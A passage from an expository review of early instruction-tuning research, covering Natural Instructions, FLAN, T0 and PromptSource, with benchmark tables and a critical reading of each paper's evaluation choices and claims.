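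However, some of the unseen tasks may have been similar to training tasks. MC-TACO supplied 19 of the 61 tasks, and five of these ask the model to write a question about an aspect of time, such as an event's duration or frequency. A random split could easily put one of these five in the test set and the others in the training set. Mishra and colleagues therefore also ran tests that held out a whole category, all the tasks from one dataset, or a single task, and instructions helped in these tests too.

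### The comparison with GPT-3

With full instructions, GPT-3 scored 24 on the same test tasks, eight points below a fine-tuned BART model about 1,200 times smaller. When Mishra and colleagues removed the negative examples, GPT-3 rose to 44 and BART only to 35, so the evidence for fine-tuning on instructions depends on the format used.

This GPT-3 was not a raw model either, because the final version of the paper used "davinci-instruct", an engine from OpenAI's own early work on following instructions. It was untuned only in the sense that Mishra and colleagues had not trained it on their tasks. With the same instructions, the instruct engine scored 47 on answering Quoref questions, while raw GPT-3 scored 13. On DROP, a harder reading dataset, they scored 10 and 3.

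An earlier version of the paper gives a better comparison because it used raw GPT-3. It trained BART on 26 tasks and tested both models on the other 35, so its scores are not directly comparable with those above.

| Text before the input | BART, fine-tuned on other tasks | Raw GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | Not tested |
| Prompt | 22 | 14 |
| Prompt and definition | 27 | 16 |
| Positive examples only | 26 | 24 |
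| All fields | 28 | 24 |

Most of BART's gain came from the description. The prompt and definition, with no examples, raised its score from 17 to 27, and the full instruction added only one more point. For raw GPT-3, adding the definition to the prompt raised the score by two points, while positive examples alone scored ten points higher than the prompt. This suggests that fine-tuning taught BART to use written descriptions, which raw GPT-3 could do only weakly. The evidence is limited because the two models differ in design as well as size, and Mishra and colleagues tested GPT-3 on only 50 examples per task.

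They also removed and added fields one at a time for raw GPT-3 on three tasks. With all fields, GPT-3 scored 18. Removing the positive examples lowered the score to 13, and removing the negative examples raised it to 23. Adding the "things to avoid" field to the bare prompt raised the score from 13 to 15. So examples of what to avoid made GPT-3 worse, while warnings in prose helped slightly, which fits Efrat and Levy's argument that instructions can rule things out. A model trained to continue text may imitate the bad examples.

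Some of BART's lead over raw GPT-3 came from ending its outputs once the answer was complete. Mishra and colleagues inspected 30 outputs for each of three tasks. GPT-3 added redundant text to all of its outputs on a fill-in-the-blank task and to 87% on a task of writing science questions, while BART added none on either. However, BART wrote more vague or invalid science questions (45% against 30%). Because ROUGE-L penalizes extra words, a model can score higher by learning the expected form of an answer, even if the content does not improve.

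### The claim to be first

Weller and colleagues trained T5 on hundreds of task descriptions, tested it on hundreds of new ones, and found that its performance collapsed without the descriptions. Five months later, Mishra and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to show that instructions improve cross-task generalization, a claim that is too broad if taken literally.

ZEST covers only questions about a passage, though, and removing the question leaves no task to perform. In Natural Instructions, BART could still score 13 without an instruction, which provided a meaningful baseline for measuring what the instruction added. Zhong and colleagues' comparison does not isolate this effect, because their baseline, UnifiedQA, received the same questions as the meta-tuned model. The 3.3-point difference therefore reflects the extra training, not the presence of a description.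 *CrossFit* had no condition in which a model learned a new task from its description, and the Turking Test involved no training.

Mishra and colleagues were still the first of these groups to compare training with and without instructions across several kinds of task, including ones that require writing, and to show that additional training tasks helped only when the model had instructions. But Efrat and Levy had already used guidance written for crowdworkers as model input, and others had formalized learning from descriptions. Mishra and colleagues trace the idea of learning from instructions to a 2014 paper by Dan Goldwasser and Dan Roth.

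The spring 2021 experiments did not test what larger models would gain. BART-base has 140 million parameters and the main meta-tuned model had 770 million, although the 11-billion-parameter T5 had been publicly available for more than a year. Zhong and colleagues predicted from their results that meta-tuning would work better on larger models.

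## FLAN: instruction tuning at 137 billion parameters

In September 2021, Wei and colleagues at Google applied the method to a model with 137 billion parameters, almost 180 times as many as the main model that Zhong and colleagues had tuned in April. The training mixture for the resulting model, FLAN, included translation, summarization and quiz questions as well as classification. The instructions were typically a single sentence, much shorter than the guidance in Natural Instructions.

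### Sixty-two datasets rewritten as instructions

Wei and colleagues converted 62 public datasets into instructions and answers, because creating a large set from scratch would have taken too much work. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters.

| Cluster | Datasets | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 11 | Shorten articles, emails or conversations |
| Translation | 8 | Translate between English and another language |
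| Natural language inference (NLI) | 7 | Decide whether one text follows from another |
| Reading comprehension | 5 | Answer a question about a passage |
| Commonsense reasoning | 4 | Choose a plausible cause, method or ending |
| Sentiment | 4 | Classify a review or tweet as positive or negative |
| Paraphrase detection | 4 | Decide whether two sentences mean the same |
| Structured data to text | 4 | Turn a set of facts into sentences |
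| Closed-book question answering | 3 | Answer from memory, without a passage |
| Coreference | 3 | Work out what a pronoun refers to |
| Reading comprehension with common sense | 2 | Answer questions that need more than the passage |
| Miscellaneous | 7 | Various, including mathematics and judging grammar |

FLAN uses ten handwritten prompt templates for each dataset. One natural language inference example has a premise about the cosmonaut Valery Polyakov, who spent a record 438 days in space, and the hypothesis that Russians hold the record for the longest stay in space. One template reads "Based on the paragraph above, can we conclude that" followed by the hypothesis. Another reads "Can we infer the following?" The target is "yes" in both cases. During training, each example appears in a randomly chosen template.

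Wei and colleagues reversed the task in up to three of the ten templates to make the instructions more varied. In a reversed template for a sentiment dataset, the model receives the label and has to write a matching movie review, so the original input becomes the target.

FLAN also inherited errors from the public datasets it reused. The translation example printed in the paper pairs an English sentence about the town of Nordenham with a German sentence about a slope in Loyermoor.

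Brown and colleagues had often tested GPT-3 on classification by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no", and picking the more probable one. This can go wrong when the same answer can be worded in many ways. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.20, "certainly" 0.15, "it does" 0.10 and "no" 0.30, the comparison picks "no", although the affirmative answers add up to 0.45. FLAN's classification prompts therefore end with the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers, to show the model which wording to use.

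### Holding out whole clusters

RTE and MNLI are both NLI datasets. If a dataset counts as unseen whenever a model has not trained on it, RTE is unseen even for a model that has trained on all of MNLI. Bosma and Wei worried that such similar training data would skew the results. Kelvin Guu, one of the paper's nine authors, proposed the rule that FLAN uses, under which a dataset counts as unseen only if the training mixture contained nothing from any cluster it belongs to.

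This evaluation requires a separate model for each cluster tested. The researchers tuned the base model on everything except NLI to measure NLI, then started again from the base model and left out only translation to measure translation. The published scores for "FLAN" therefore come from several models.

Some clusters overlap, so Wei and colleagues sometimes held out more than the cluster being tested. When testing either NLI or paraphrase detection, they dropped both from the training mixture, because two sentences with the same meaning also entail each other. When testing reading comprehension with common sense, they also dropped reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning.

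The FLAN paper concedes that its grouping of datasets is partly subjective, and some training and test tasks remained similar. WNLI is in the NLI cluster and WSC273 in the coreference cluster, but both come from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about pronouns. BoolQ, the yes/no dataset on which UnifiedQA had done poorly, is in the reading comprehension cluster, so FLAN still trained on it before the NLI test. The paper's sample BoolQ prompt gives a passage, asks "Can we conclude that", and offers "no" and "yes" as options. The sample RTE prompt has almost the same form. FLAN's NLI results therefore show transfer to new data and a somewhat different question, but the model had been trained on prompts much like those in the test.

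### Training and the capped mixture

Google had pre-trained the base model, LaMDA-PT, on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, code, dialogue and Wikipedia. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned it for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the pre-training text. They used a learning rate of 0.00003 and limited inputs to 1,024 tokens and targets to 256. In most summarization datasets the average input is longer than 1,024 tokens, so the researchers trained the model on summarization but did not test the model on it.

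The datasets ranged from CB, an NLI set with 250 training examples, to translation sets with more than ten million. Wei and colleagues kept at most 30,000 examples from each, then sampled with Raffel and colleagues' formula from T5. They set the formula's limit $K$ to 3,000, so a dataset gained no extra weight from examples beyond its first 3,000.

A mixture of CB, RTE and a translation dataset with ten million pairs shows the effect. CB had 200 training examples and RTE had 2,290 after the researchers set some aside to compare templates.

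| Dataset | Training examples | Share with no limits | Share after keeping 30,000 | Share with $K$ = 3,000 as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 200 | 0.002% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| RTE | 2,290 | 0.02% | 7.0% | 41.7% |
| Translation | 10,000,000 | 99.98% | 92.3% | 54.6% |

The weights in the last column are 200, 2,290 and 3,000, for a total of 5,490, so the translation set gets about 55% of the draws. Each CB example is drawn ten times as often as each of the 30,000 translation pairs.

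The limit applied to each dataset, not each cluster, so summarization, with eleven datasets, made up much more of the mixture than closed-book question answering, with three. Wei and colleagues did not test other ways of balancing the mixture. *The Flan Collection*, a later Google paper on a larger set of instruction data, concludes that task balancing is critical to the method and that researchers had overlooked it.

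### GPT-3 and the untuned model as controls

Wei and colleagues tested each dataset with up to ten templates. They reported the average score and the score of the template that did best on a small development set. With the best template, zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. FLAN's average score beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 19, so the choice of template hardly affects the zero-shot comparison.

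An early version of the paper reported 19, even with the best template. The difference came from TriviaQA, where the researchers had tested FLAN on different questions from those used for GPT-3. FLAN scored higher than GPT-3 when both were tested on the same questions.

FLAN and GPT-3 differ in their base models as well as their tuning. GPT-3 is larger, and OpenAI trained it on different text, from a corpus about a fifth the size of FLAN's. The untuned LaMDA-PT is therefore the better control. The table averages the published scores within each group of datasets, and FLAN's score on each dataset is its average over templates. Translation scores are in BLEU, and the others are mostly percentages of correct answers.

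| Datasets | LaMDA-PT, zero-shot | LaMDA-PT, few-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI (5) | 47.0 | 44.5 | 42.9 | 53.2 | 56.2 |
| Reading comprehension (3) | 60.9 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 72.6 | 77.4 |
| Closed-book questions (4) | 35.9 | 53.9 | 49.8 | 55.7 | 56.6 |
| Translation (6) | 10.0 | 31.7 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 31.0 |
| Commonsense and coreference (7) | 77.7 | 75.6 | 83.3 | 85.2 | 76.6 |

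The measured gain from instruction tuning can depend heavily on which model FLAN is compared with. On BoolQ, FLAN scored 80.2% and zero-shot GPT-3 scored 60.5%, but the whole lead came from FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, which scored 81.0% before any tuning. In translation, the comparison with GPT-3 understates the gain from tuning, because FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 by 9 BLEU and its own base model by 21.

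Like other raw models, LaMDA-PT tended to continue a bare instruction instead of following it, so the researchers had to use GPT-3's prompts. Those prompts may not have suited LaMDA-PT, which makes it a weaker control.

A few examples in the prompt raised the untuned model, LaMDA-PT, from 10.0 to 31.7 BLEU in translation, slightly above zero-shot FLAN. LaMDA-PT could evidently translate already, and tuning mostly let it do so from an instruction alone. The same is largely true of closed-book questions. On NLI, however, examples in the prompt did not help LaMDA-PT at all, while tuning on other tasks raised its score by nine points. I would not attribute all of that gain to general instruction following, because the BoolQ prompts closely resemble the NLI ones.

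Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 did poorly on NLI because it reads text in only one direction. FLAN has the same limitation but does better, so this cannot fully explain GPT-3's results. Wei and colleagues think the phrasing also contributed, because an NLI item is more natural as a question than as a sentence to continue.

The NLI scores are still modest. On the three parts of ANLI, where guessing gets 33%, FLAN averaged between 44% and 48%. On CB it averaged 64.1% over all templates and 83.9% with the best one, but the test set has only 56 examples, so each answer is worth almost two points. On RTE it scored 78.3%, compared with 92.5% for T5 fine-tuned on that task. FLAN also failed some simple requests. Like GPT-2 in the Turking Test, it could not reliably pick out a word by its position, here the second word of a sentence. When told to answer a question in Danish, it translated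 the question instead.

Even when a task is left out of fine-tuning, its test examples may have appeared in the pre-training data. Wei and colleagues checked for this by searching for word sequences, typically about 13 words long, that appeared in both the test examples and the pre-training data. Only 14 of the 1,000 examples in the first part of ANLI had no overlap, but nearly all the overlaps were in the passages, which come from Wikipedia, and not in the hypotheses that the model had to judge. Across the datasets, they found no tendency for FLAN to do worse on examples without overlap.

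### Tasks that are already sentence completion

Tuning brought no average gain on the seven commonsense and coreference datasets in the last row of the table, and FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of them. Many of these tasks come as unfinished text. HellaSwag, for example, gives the beginning of a description and four possible continuations, and Winogrande can be written as a sentence with two possible endings.

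Wei and colleagues argue that instructions are largely redundant here because the task is the same as the pre-training objective. LaMDA-PT was already trained to predict likely continuations, so a prompt such as "How does the sentence end?" adds no new information. For some of these datasets, the OPTIONS list even lowered FLAN's scores, so the researchers went back to comparing the probabilities of the endings.

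| Dataset | LaMDA-PT | FLAN | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 79.5 | 92.2 | +12.7 |
| CoPA | 90.0 | 90.6 | +0.6 |
| PiQA | 80.3 | 80.9 | +0.6 |
| WSC273 | 81.0 | 80.8 | −0.2 |
| HellaSwag | 57.0 | 56.4 | −0.6 |
| Winogrande | 68.3 | 67.3 | −1.0 |
| ReCoRD | 87.8 | 67.8 | −20.0 |

If the instruction is redundant, tuning should leave the score roughly where it was. That explanation fits the five datasets that changed by a point or less, but it fits the other two poorly. FLAN gained almost 13 points on StoryCloze, even though supplying the last sentence of a short story is also a continuation task. It lost 20 points on ReCoRD, where the model completes a news passage with the right name. Tuning may have made the model worse at judging plain continuations in this format, and a single worked example in the prompt brought the ReCoRD score back up to 77.0.

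### More clusters, datasets and templates

To test whether tuning on more task clusters helps, Wei and colleagues held out NLI, closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning, then tuned models on one to seven of the remaining clusters, added roughly in order of size.

| Clusters in training | Last cluster added | Average on the three held-out clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarization | 49.9 |
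| 2 | Translation | 55.0 |
| 3 | Reading comprehension | 59.3 |
| 4 | Sentiment | 59.2 |
| 5 | Structured data to text | 60.8 |
| 6 | Coreference | 61.9 |
| 7 | A final group of two datasets | 63.5 |

LaMDA-PT's published scores on the same three clusters average about 53. So tuning on summarization alone seems to have made the model slightly worse at other tasks, and tuning helped only as more clusters were added. Scores were still rising at seven clusters.

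Translation helped more than reading comprehension, although it looks less like the test tasks. But the experiment added the clusters in only one order, so it cannot show which cluster is the most useful. Sentiment, for example, might have helped more if it had been added first.

Adding a cluster also adds datasets, so a further experiment kept the seven clusters fixed and varied the number of datasets from each. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one raised the held-out average by almost 10%.

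Writing templates was the most laborious part of the method, but the extra ones seem to have contributed little to these scores. The researchers had written ten per dataset so that the model would not memorize a particular wording. When they compared one, four and ten templates per dataset, the effect was negligible with one dataset per cluster and disappeared with four datasets. They suggest that models of this size may not easily overfit to a single task.

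When Wei and colleagues trained and tested FLAN with up to 16 worked examples in the prompt, its average score rose in every task cluster, with the largest gains on tasks with long or complex outputs. The examples also made FLAN less sensitive to the prompt's wording. On CB, the standard deviation across templates fell from 14.7 points to 4.4. FLAN also performed better than LaMDA-PT with soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed before the input.

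### Model size

Wei and colleagues held out the same three clusters and tuned models of five sizes: 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Instruction tuning substantially improved the two largest models on the held-out tasks. It made the three smaller models worse on those tasks, even though all five improved on the tasks they had trained on.

Their tentative explanation is that learning roughly 40 tasks may use all of a small model's capacity, leaving it worse at new ones. A large model would also use some capacity on those tasks, but it would learn from them how to follow instructions and have enough capacity left to apply this to new tasks. *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a 2026 textbook, still presents the result with this explanation.

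*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the original experiment accurately, but the experiment does not establish a general minimum model size for instruction tuning. Mishra and colleagues had already improved BART on unseen tasks at 140 million parameters, and Zhong and colleagues had seen gains at 770 million. T0 soon succeeded with 11 billion. Wei and colleagues tested no models between 8 and 68 billion parameters, used one model family, and held out only one set of task clusters, so the threshold they found could depend on any of these choices.

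More recent comparisons give mixed results for small models. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that small models now gain the most on Math-500, a set of mathematics problems. With 20 attempts per problem, the base version of a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model solved 29.0% of the problems at least once, and the instruction-tuned version solved 67.2%. Large base models often matched their tuned versions. This test differs from FLAN's because the tuning data was not chosen to exclude mathematics. *CLASS-IT* (2025), which tuned very small models trained on limited amounts of text, is closer to FLAN's finding. Instruction tuning helped somewhat when the models were then fine-tuned on a task, but the benefit was less apparent zero-shot.

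### Training without the instructions

To test whether FLAN's gains came from the instructions or from multitask training alone, Wei and colleagues tuned LaMDA-PT on the same tasks in two other formats. One had only inputs and outputs, so a translation example was "The dog runs" and its French version. The other put the task and dataset names before the input, as in "[Translation: WMT'14 to French] The dog runs", which is close to a T5 prefix.

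| Format in training | Format in testing | NLI | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Inputs only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset names | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset names | Dataset names | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

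Untuned LaMDA-PT averages about 38 on the same four clusters, based on its zero-shot scores above. Training on bare inputs and outputs therefore gave no overall improvement. Training with dataset names produced about half of FLAN's 17-point gain, and the written instructions account for the rest. These proportions are rough because the untuned model used different prompts.

The apparent exception is NLI, where the model that used dataset names in both training and testing beat FLAN only because of CB, which has 56 test examples. Without CB, both models average about 54. Matching FLAN is still surprising for a model given T5-style labels on a kind of task it had never trained on. However, a label such as "Translation" is an English word, and a model trained on trillions of tokens may well have learned its meaning.

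The experiment shows that training with instructions works better than training with labels. It did not test misleading instructions, so it can't establish how closely the model attends to what the instructions say.

### What FLAN inherited and what it added

Most of FLAN's method came from earlier work. Phrasing tasks in natural language goes back to decaNLP, and the capped mixture of datasets goes back to T5. Weller et al., Mishra et al., and Zhong et al. had already trained models on written task descriptions and tested them on unseen tasks.

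Holding out similar datasets also had precedents. Zhong and colleagues had used tags to keep related datasets apart, and Mishra and colleagues had run a test with a whole category left out. Wei and colleagues based all their main results on the stricter rule and applied it to a much wider range of tasks.

FLAN's largest addition to earlier work was scale. It is about 1,000 times the size of the BART model used for Natural Instructions, and experiments at five sizes showed that results from a small model could not simply be extended to a large one. Its ablations were also more informative than earlier ones because they compared instructions against both dataset names and no instructions.

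The paper also gave the method its name. In the blog post announcing the later paper *The Flan Collection*, Longpre and Roberts (2023) credit FLAN with introducing "instruction tuning". That credit is fair for the name and the large-scale demonstration, but it goes too far for the idea. Wei and colleagues themselves pointed to OpenAI's "Instruct Series", a competitor of similar size that apparently had similar goals but no published paper yet.

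## T0, PromptSource and the BigScience workshop

In October 2021, a month after the FLAN paper, a group of volunteers released T0, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) describes nearly the same method as FLAN. T0 was only slightly larger than the 8-billion-parameter model that instruction tuning had made worse in the FLAN experiments, yet it beat GPT-3 on most of the paper's tests.

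### A workshop built around a supercomputer

The volunteers belonged to BigScience, a research workshop whose main aim was to train a large multilingual language model in public. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli et al., 2022) traces the workshop to conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, and Stéphane Requena and Pierre-François Lavallée of GENCI and IDRIS, the French organizations behind the Jean Zay supercomputer. Jean Zay had close to 2,700 graphics processors. Companies were training most models of around 100 billion parameters privately, and a grant of time on Jean Zay would let outside researchers build one. The workshop produced BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (2023) counts more than 1,000 volunteers between May 2021 and July 2022.

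BigScience divided the work among groups, which grew in number from 10 initial proposals to 30. Members talked on Slack, wrote in shared documents and settled many technical questions through code reviews on GitHub. Victor Sanh of Hugging Face and Stephen Bach of Brown University led the prompt-engineering group. Colin Raffel, the first author of the T5 paper, proposed the research direction and trained all the models. Anyone whose prompts were accepted for at least three datasets became a co-author.

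T0 came from outside the large laboratories, but the group built it on T5, which Google had already released, so they did not have to wait for BLOOM. Google also donated the computing time for training, while the evaluations ran on Jean Zay. One training run of the 11-billion-parameter model took 27 hours on a 512-core system of Google's TPU chips.

### Writing prompts with PromptSource

The group collected prompts through an open call and a hackathon. Contributors in different countries had to write prompts in one format that a program could apply to every record of a dataset, so the group built a tool for writing them. *PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022) treats a prompt as a function that turns a record into an input text and a target text, which makes writing one closer to programming than to labelling data.

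PromptSource's developers first tried ordinary program code, which was flexible but hard to analyse. Fixed rules were easier to analyse, but no manageable set of rules covered all the datasets. They settled on Jinja, a templating language designed for web pages, which lets a prompt writer write normal text and mark the gaps with field names.

The table follows one record from RTE, a natural language inference (NLI) dataset, through one of its templates. A label of 0 means the hypothesis follows from the premise, and 1 means it does not.

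| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Premise | No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet. |
| Hypothesis | The same sentence without "No" and "Yet" |
| Label | 1 |
| Input template | `{{premise}} Question: Does this imply that "{{hypothesis}}"? Yes or no?` |
| Answer choices | Yes, No |
| Target template | `{{answer_choices[label]}}` |
| Finished input | No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet. Question: Does this imply that "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq."? Yes or no? |
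| Finished target | No |

Jinja replaces each name in double braces with the contents of that field. It counts from zero, so label 1 picks the second answer choice, "No". Another template for the same record ends in "True or False?" and uses those two words as its answer choices, so the target is "False". The RTE templates skip records with the label −1, which marks a missing answer.

Contributors wrote templates on a web page that showed the finished prompt beside the template after each save. A second view let them scroll through many records to find cases where the template went wrong, and a third listed how many prompts each dataset already had. Other contributors reviewed every template before it entered the shared collection.

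The review rules were fairly light. A prompt had to be in natural language and clear to an adult with no specialist knowledge, which ruled out code. The target could contain only the answer, without a phrase such as "The answer is". Reviewers also rejected prompts that required the model to count or give positions. For example, a model answering a question about a passage had to copy out the answer instead of giving its start and end positions. Early experiments suggested that prompts worked better if they listed the possible answers, so the guidelines encouraged prompt writers to list them in some prompts.

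The group also wanted variety. It asked for at least five to ten prompts per dataset and accepted some that changed the task, for example by asking for a question to fit a given answer. FLAN's reversed templates also changed tasks in this way.

The collection is called the Public Pool of Prompts, or P3. Sanh and colleagues count 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, from 36 contributors at 24 institutions in 8 countries. Bach and colleagues count 2,052 prompts for 170 datasets as of January 2022, from almost 50 contributors. The T0 experiments used only 62 of the datasets.

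### One model with four kinds of task held out

T5 is an encoder-decoder model, while GPT-3 and LaMDA-PT have only a decoder. T5's encoder processes the whole input, with each token able to draw on the tokens before and after it, and its decoder then generates the answer. In a decoder-only model, each token can draw only on earlier ones. Google had also pre-trained T5 differently, by removing short stretches of text and training the model to fill the gaps, which is called masked language modelling.

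T5 was pretrained to fill gaps in text, which is poor preparation for answering a prompt. Sanh and colleagues therefore started from T5+LM, a version of T5 that Google researchers had trained on a further 100 billion tokens to continue ordinary text. They also used T5+LM as their control, since it is the same model without the multitask training.

They sorted the 62 datasets into 12 kinds of task and held out four:

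- natural language inference
- coreference, or working out what a pronoun refers to
- sentence completion
- word sense disambiguation, which here means deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences

The BigScience researchers trained T0 on 39 datasets from eight task types and held out the other types for testing. Unlike the FLAN team, they could test a single model on all the held-out tasks.

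Wei and colleagues had removed paraphrase detection from training before testing NLI, but Sanh and colleagues kept it. A member of Sanh's team had checked RTE and ANLI by hand and found almost no entailment examples that were also paraphrases. The team also cited earlier work in which training on paraphrases before RTE had lowered the RTE score. Both choices are defensible, but the difference makes the two models' NLI scores harder to compare.

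T0 has three other versions. T0+ also trains on ten datasets that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3. T0++ adds six more from SuperGLUE, so NLI is the only one of the four kinds of task still fully held out. T0 (3B) has the same training data as T0 but starts from a 3-billion-parameter T5+LM.

For each test dataset, Sanh and colleagues ran every prompt in P3 that kept the original task, and reported the median score and the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores. If five prompts scored 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, the median would be 60 and the interquartile range 20. Using labelled test data to pick the best prompt would give 80, but a user with a new task has no labelled data. They also decided when to stop training using only scores on the training tasks.

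### Results against GPT-3 and on BIG-bench

T0, which is about one sixteenth the size of GPT-3, matched or beat it on 9 of the 11 held-out datasets. The table gives the median accuracy of T0 and several variants, including two trained with fewer prompts per dataset. The last row is the plain average of the medians.

| Dataset | T5+LM, untuned | 1 prompt per dataset | 5.7 prompts | T0 (8.0 prompts) | T0 (3B) |
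|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 51.8 | 79.2 | 74.9 | 81.2 | 64.1 |
| CB | 33.9 | 50.9 | 64.3 | 78.6 | 50.0 |
| ANLI, part 1 | 32.9 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 33.7 |
| ANLI, part 2 | 32.9 | 38.2 | 38.6 | 39.4 | 33.4 |
| ANLI, part 3 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 | 33.3 |
| StoryCloze | 48.9 | 93.0 | 95.9 | 94.7 | 85.1 |
| CoPA | 55.0 | 87.5 | 91.7 | 90.8 | 74.9 |
| HellaSwag | 27.7 | 33.3 | 35.2 | 33.7 | 27.5 |
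| Winogrande | 50.7 | 57.2 | 58.8 | 60.5 | 50.5 |
| WSC | 57.7 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| WiC | 50.2 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 50.4 |
| Average | 43.2 | 57.3 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 51.6 |

T0 beat its untuned control on every dataset, which is better evidence for the method than the comparison with GPT-3. The gains were uneven, though. T0 nearly doubled the control's score on StoryCloze but remained close to chance on WiC.

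GPT-3 outperformed T0 on Winogrande and HellaSwag, the kind of task for which Wei and colleagues had called instructions largely redundant. Removing the instructions raised T0's median score on HellaSwag from 33.7% to 57.9%, about the same as FLAN's score, but made little difference on Winogrande.

OpenAI had published only one prompt per dataset for GPT-3, so Sanh and colleagues tried ten prompts on RTE through OpenAI's paid service. The prompt from the GPT-3 paper scored 58.8%, compared with the 63.5% OpenAI had reported. The other nine had a median of 53.0% and an interquartile range of only 1.3 points. Nearly every prompt left GPT-3 close to guessing, so the narrow range does not mean it was robust to wording.

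They also tested T0 on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual problems for probing language models. At least one version of T0 beat all of Google's baseline models on 13 of them, though this count is generous because it takes the best of three versions. On a test of logical deduction, T0 scored 55.4% and T5+LM 31.0%, but adding training datasets lowered the score to 44.2% for T0+ and 43.6% for T0++. T0 scored 52.5% at telling true statements from common misconceptions, barely more than T5+LM's 51.6%, and T0++ answered "yes" when asked whether the earth is flat.

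The project began from Radford and colleagues' hypothesis that language models gain zero-shot ability from tasks that occur implicitly in web text. T0 shows that explicit multitask training can produce this ability in a model that mostly lacked it. The experiment could not settle whether GPT-3 acquired its ability from implicit tasks.

### More prompts and more datasets

Sanh and colleagues found that extra templates helped, whereas Wei and colleagues had found that they made almost no difference. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median on 8 of the 11 datasets and narrowed the spread on 7. Adding the prompts that change the task, which brought the average to 8.0, narrowed the spread on 8 datasets. Sanh and colleagues write that this step also raised the median on 9 datasets, but their full results show increases on only 8.

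The averages in the table make the disagreement look smaller. Training with a single prompt per dataset accounts for 14 of the 19 points that separate T0 from its control, and the other prompts add the rest. Roughly half of the gain from increasing the average number of prompts per dataset from 5.7 to 8.0 comes from CB, a small dataset that had distorted some of FLAN's results. The prompts added in that step also contain new tasks, such as writing questions, so the gain may not come from varied wording alone.

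Robustness to the wording of English prompts did not extend to prompts in other languages. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) describes BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM that BigScience tuned on English prompts for datasets in many languages. On XNLI, a multilingual inference dataset, BLOOMZ averaged 53.0% with English prompts and 40.4% with prompts that people had translated into the language of the data. Adding machine-translated prompts to the training raised the 40.4% average to 43.9%.

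Sanh and colleagues tested the effect of more datasets by training T0, T0+ and T0++ on 39, 49 and 55 datasets and comparing them on the five NLI test sets held out from all three. They report that the median score across prompts rose on all five sets with each increase, but the spread narrowed on only one set from T0 to T0+ and on two from T0+ to T0++. More datasets thus improved typical performance without reliably making the model less sensitive to prompt wording.

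The full results in the same paper contradict part of this. From T0 to T0+, median accuracy fell from 81.2% to 65.0% on RTE and from 78.6% to 71.4% on CB, and it dropped slightly on the third round of ANLI. T0++ beat T0 on all five NLI datasets, but its additional training datasets included BoolQ, whose prompts resemble NLI prompts, so the improvement may be due more to which datasets were added than to how many.

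### Does instruction tuning harm small models?

Sanh and colleagues noted that their results conflicted with FLAN's, where tuning had made an 8-billion-parameter model worse at unseen tasks. Sanh and colleagues saw improvement at 3 billion. T0 (3B) beat the untuned 11-billion-parameter T5+LM by between 7 and 36 points on five datasets and stayed within a point of it on the other six. There are no published scores for an untuned 3-billion-parameter model, but it would probably have done no better than the larger one, which was near chance on most datasets. So tuning seems to have helped the small model on some tasks and done nothing on others, whereas Wei and colleagues saw a decline.

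They suggested two possible reasons. T5 is an encoder-decoder model pre-trained by filling gaps in text, which had often worked better for models that were later fine-tuned. Their prompts were also more varied than FLAN's in length and style. In one, for instance, the user is an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether to merge two questions. They left testing these ideas to others.

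BigScience and Google researchers tested the first of them six months later. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) pre-trained models of several designs on the same 168 billion tokens. The decoder-only models had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders had 11 billion, so both took about the same amount of compute. Before tuning, the decoder-only model scored highest on a suite of about 30 tasks, with 44.2% against 39.9% for the encoder-decoder. After tuning on T0's data, an encoder-decoder pre-trained to fill in missing text scored highest.

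Design therefore matters, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the decoder-only model also improved. A version with half the pre-training rose from 42.4% to 49.0% on the same suite, although three of the suite's datasets were also in T0's training data. On T0's own test tasks it scored 49.9%, compared with 41.7% for guessing. This model was of the same general type as FLAN and had fewer parameters than the one that FLAN's tuning had made worse.

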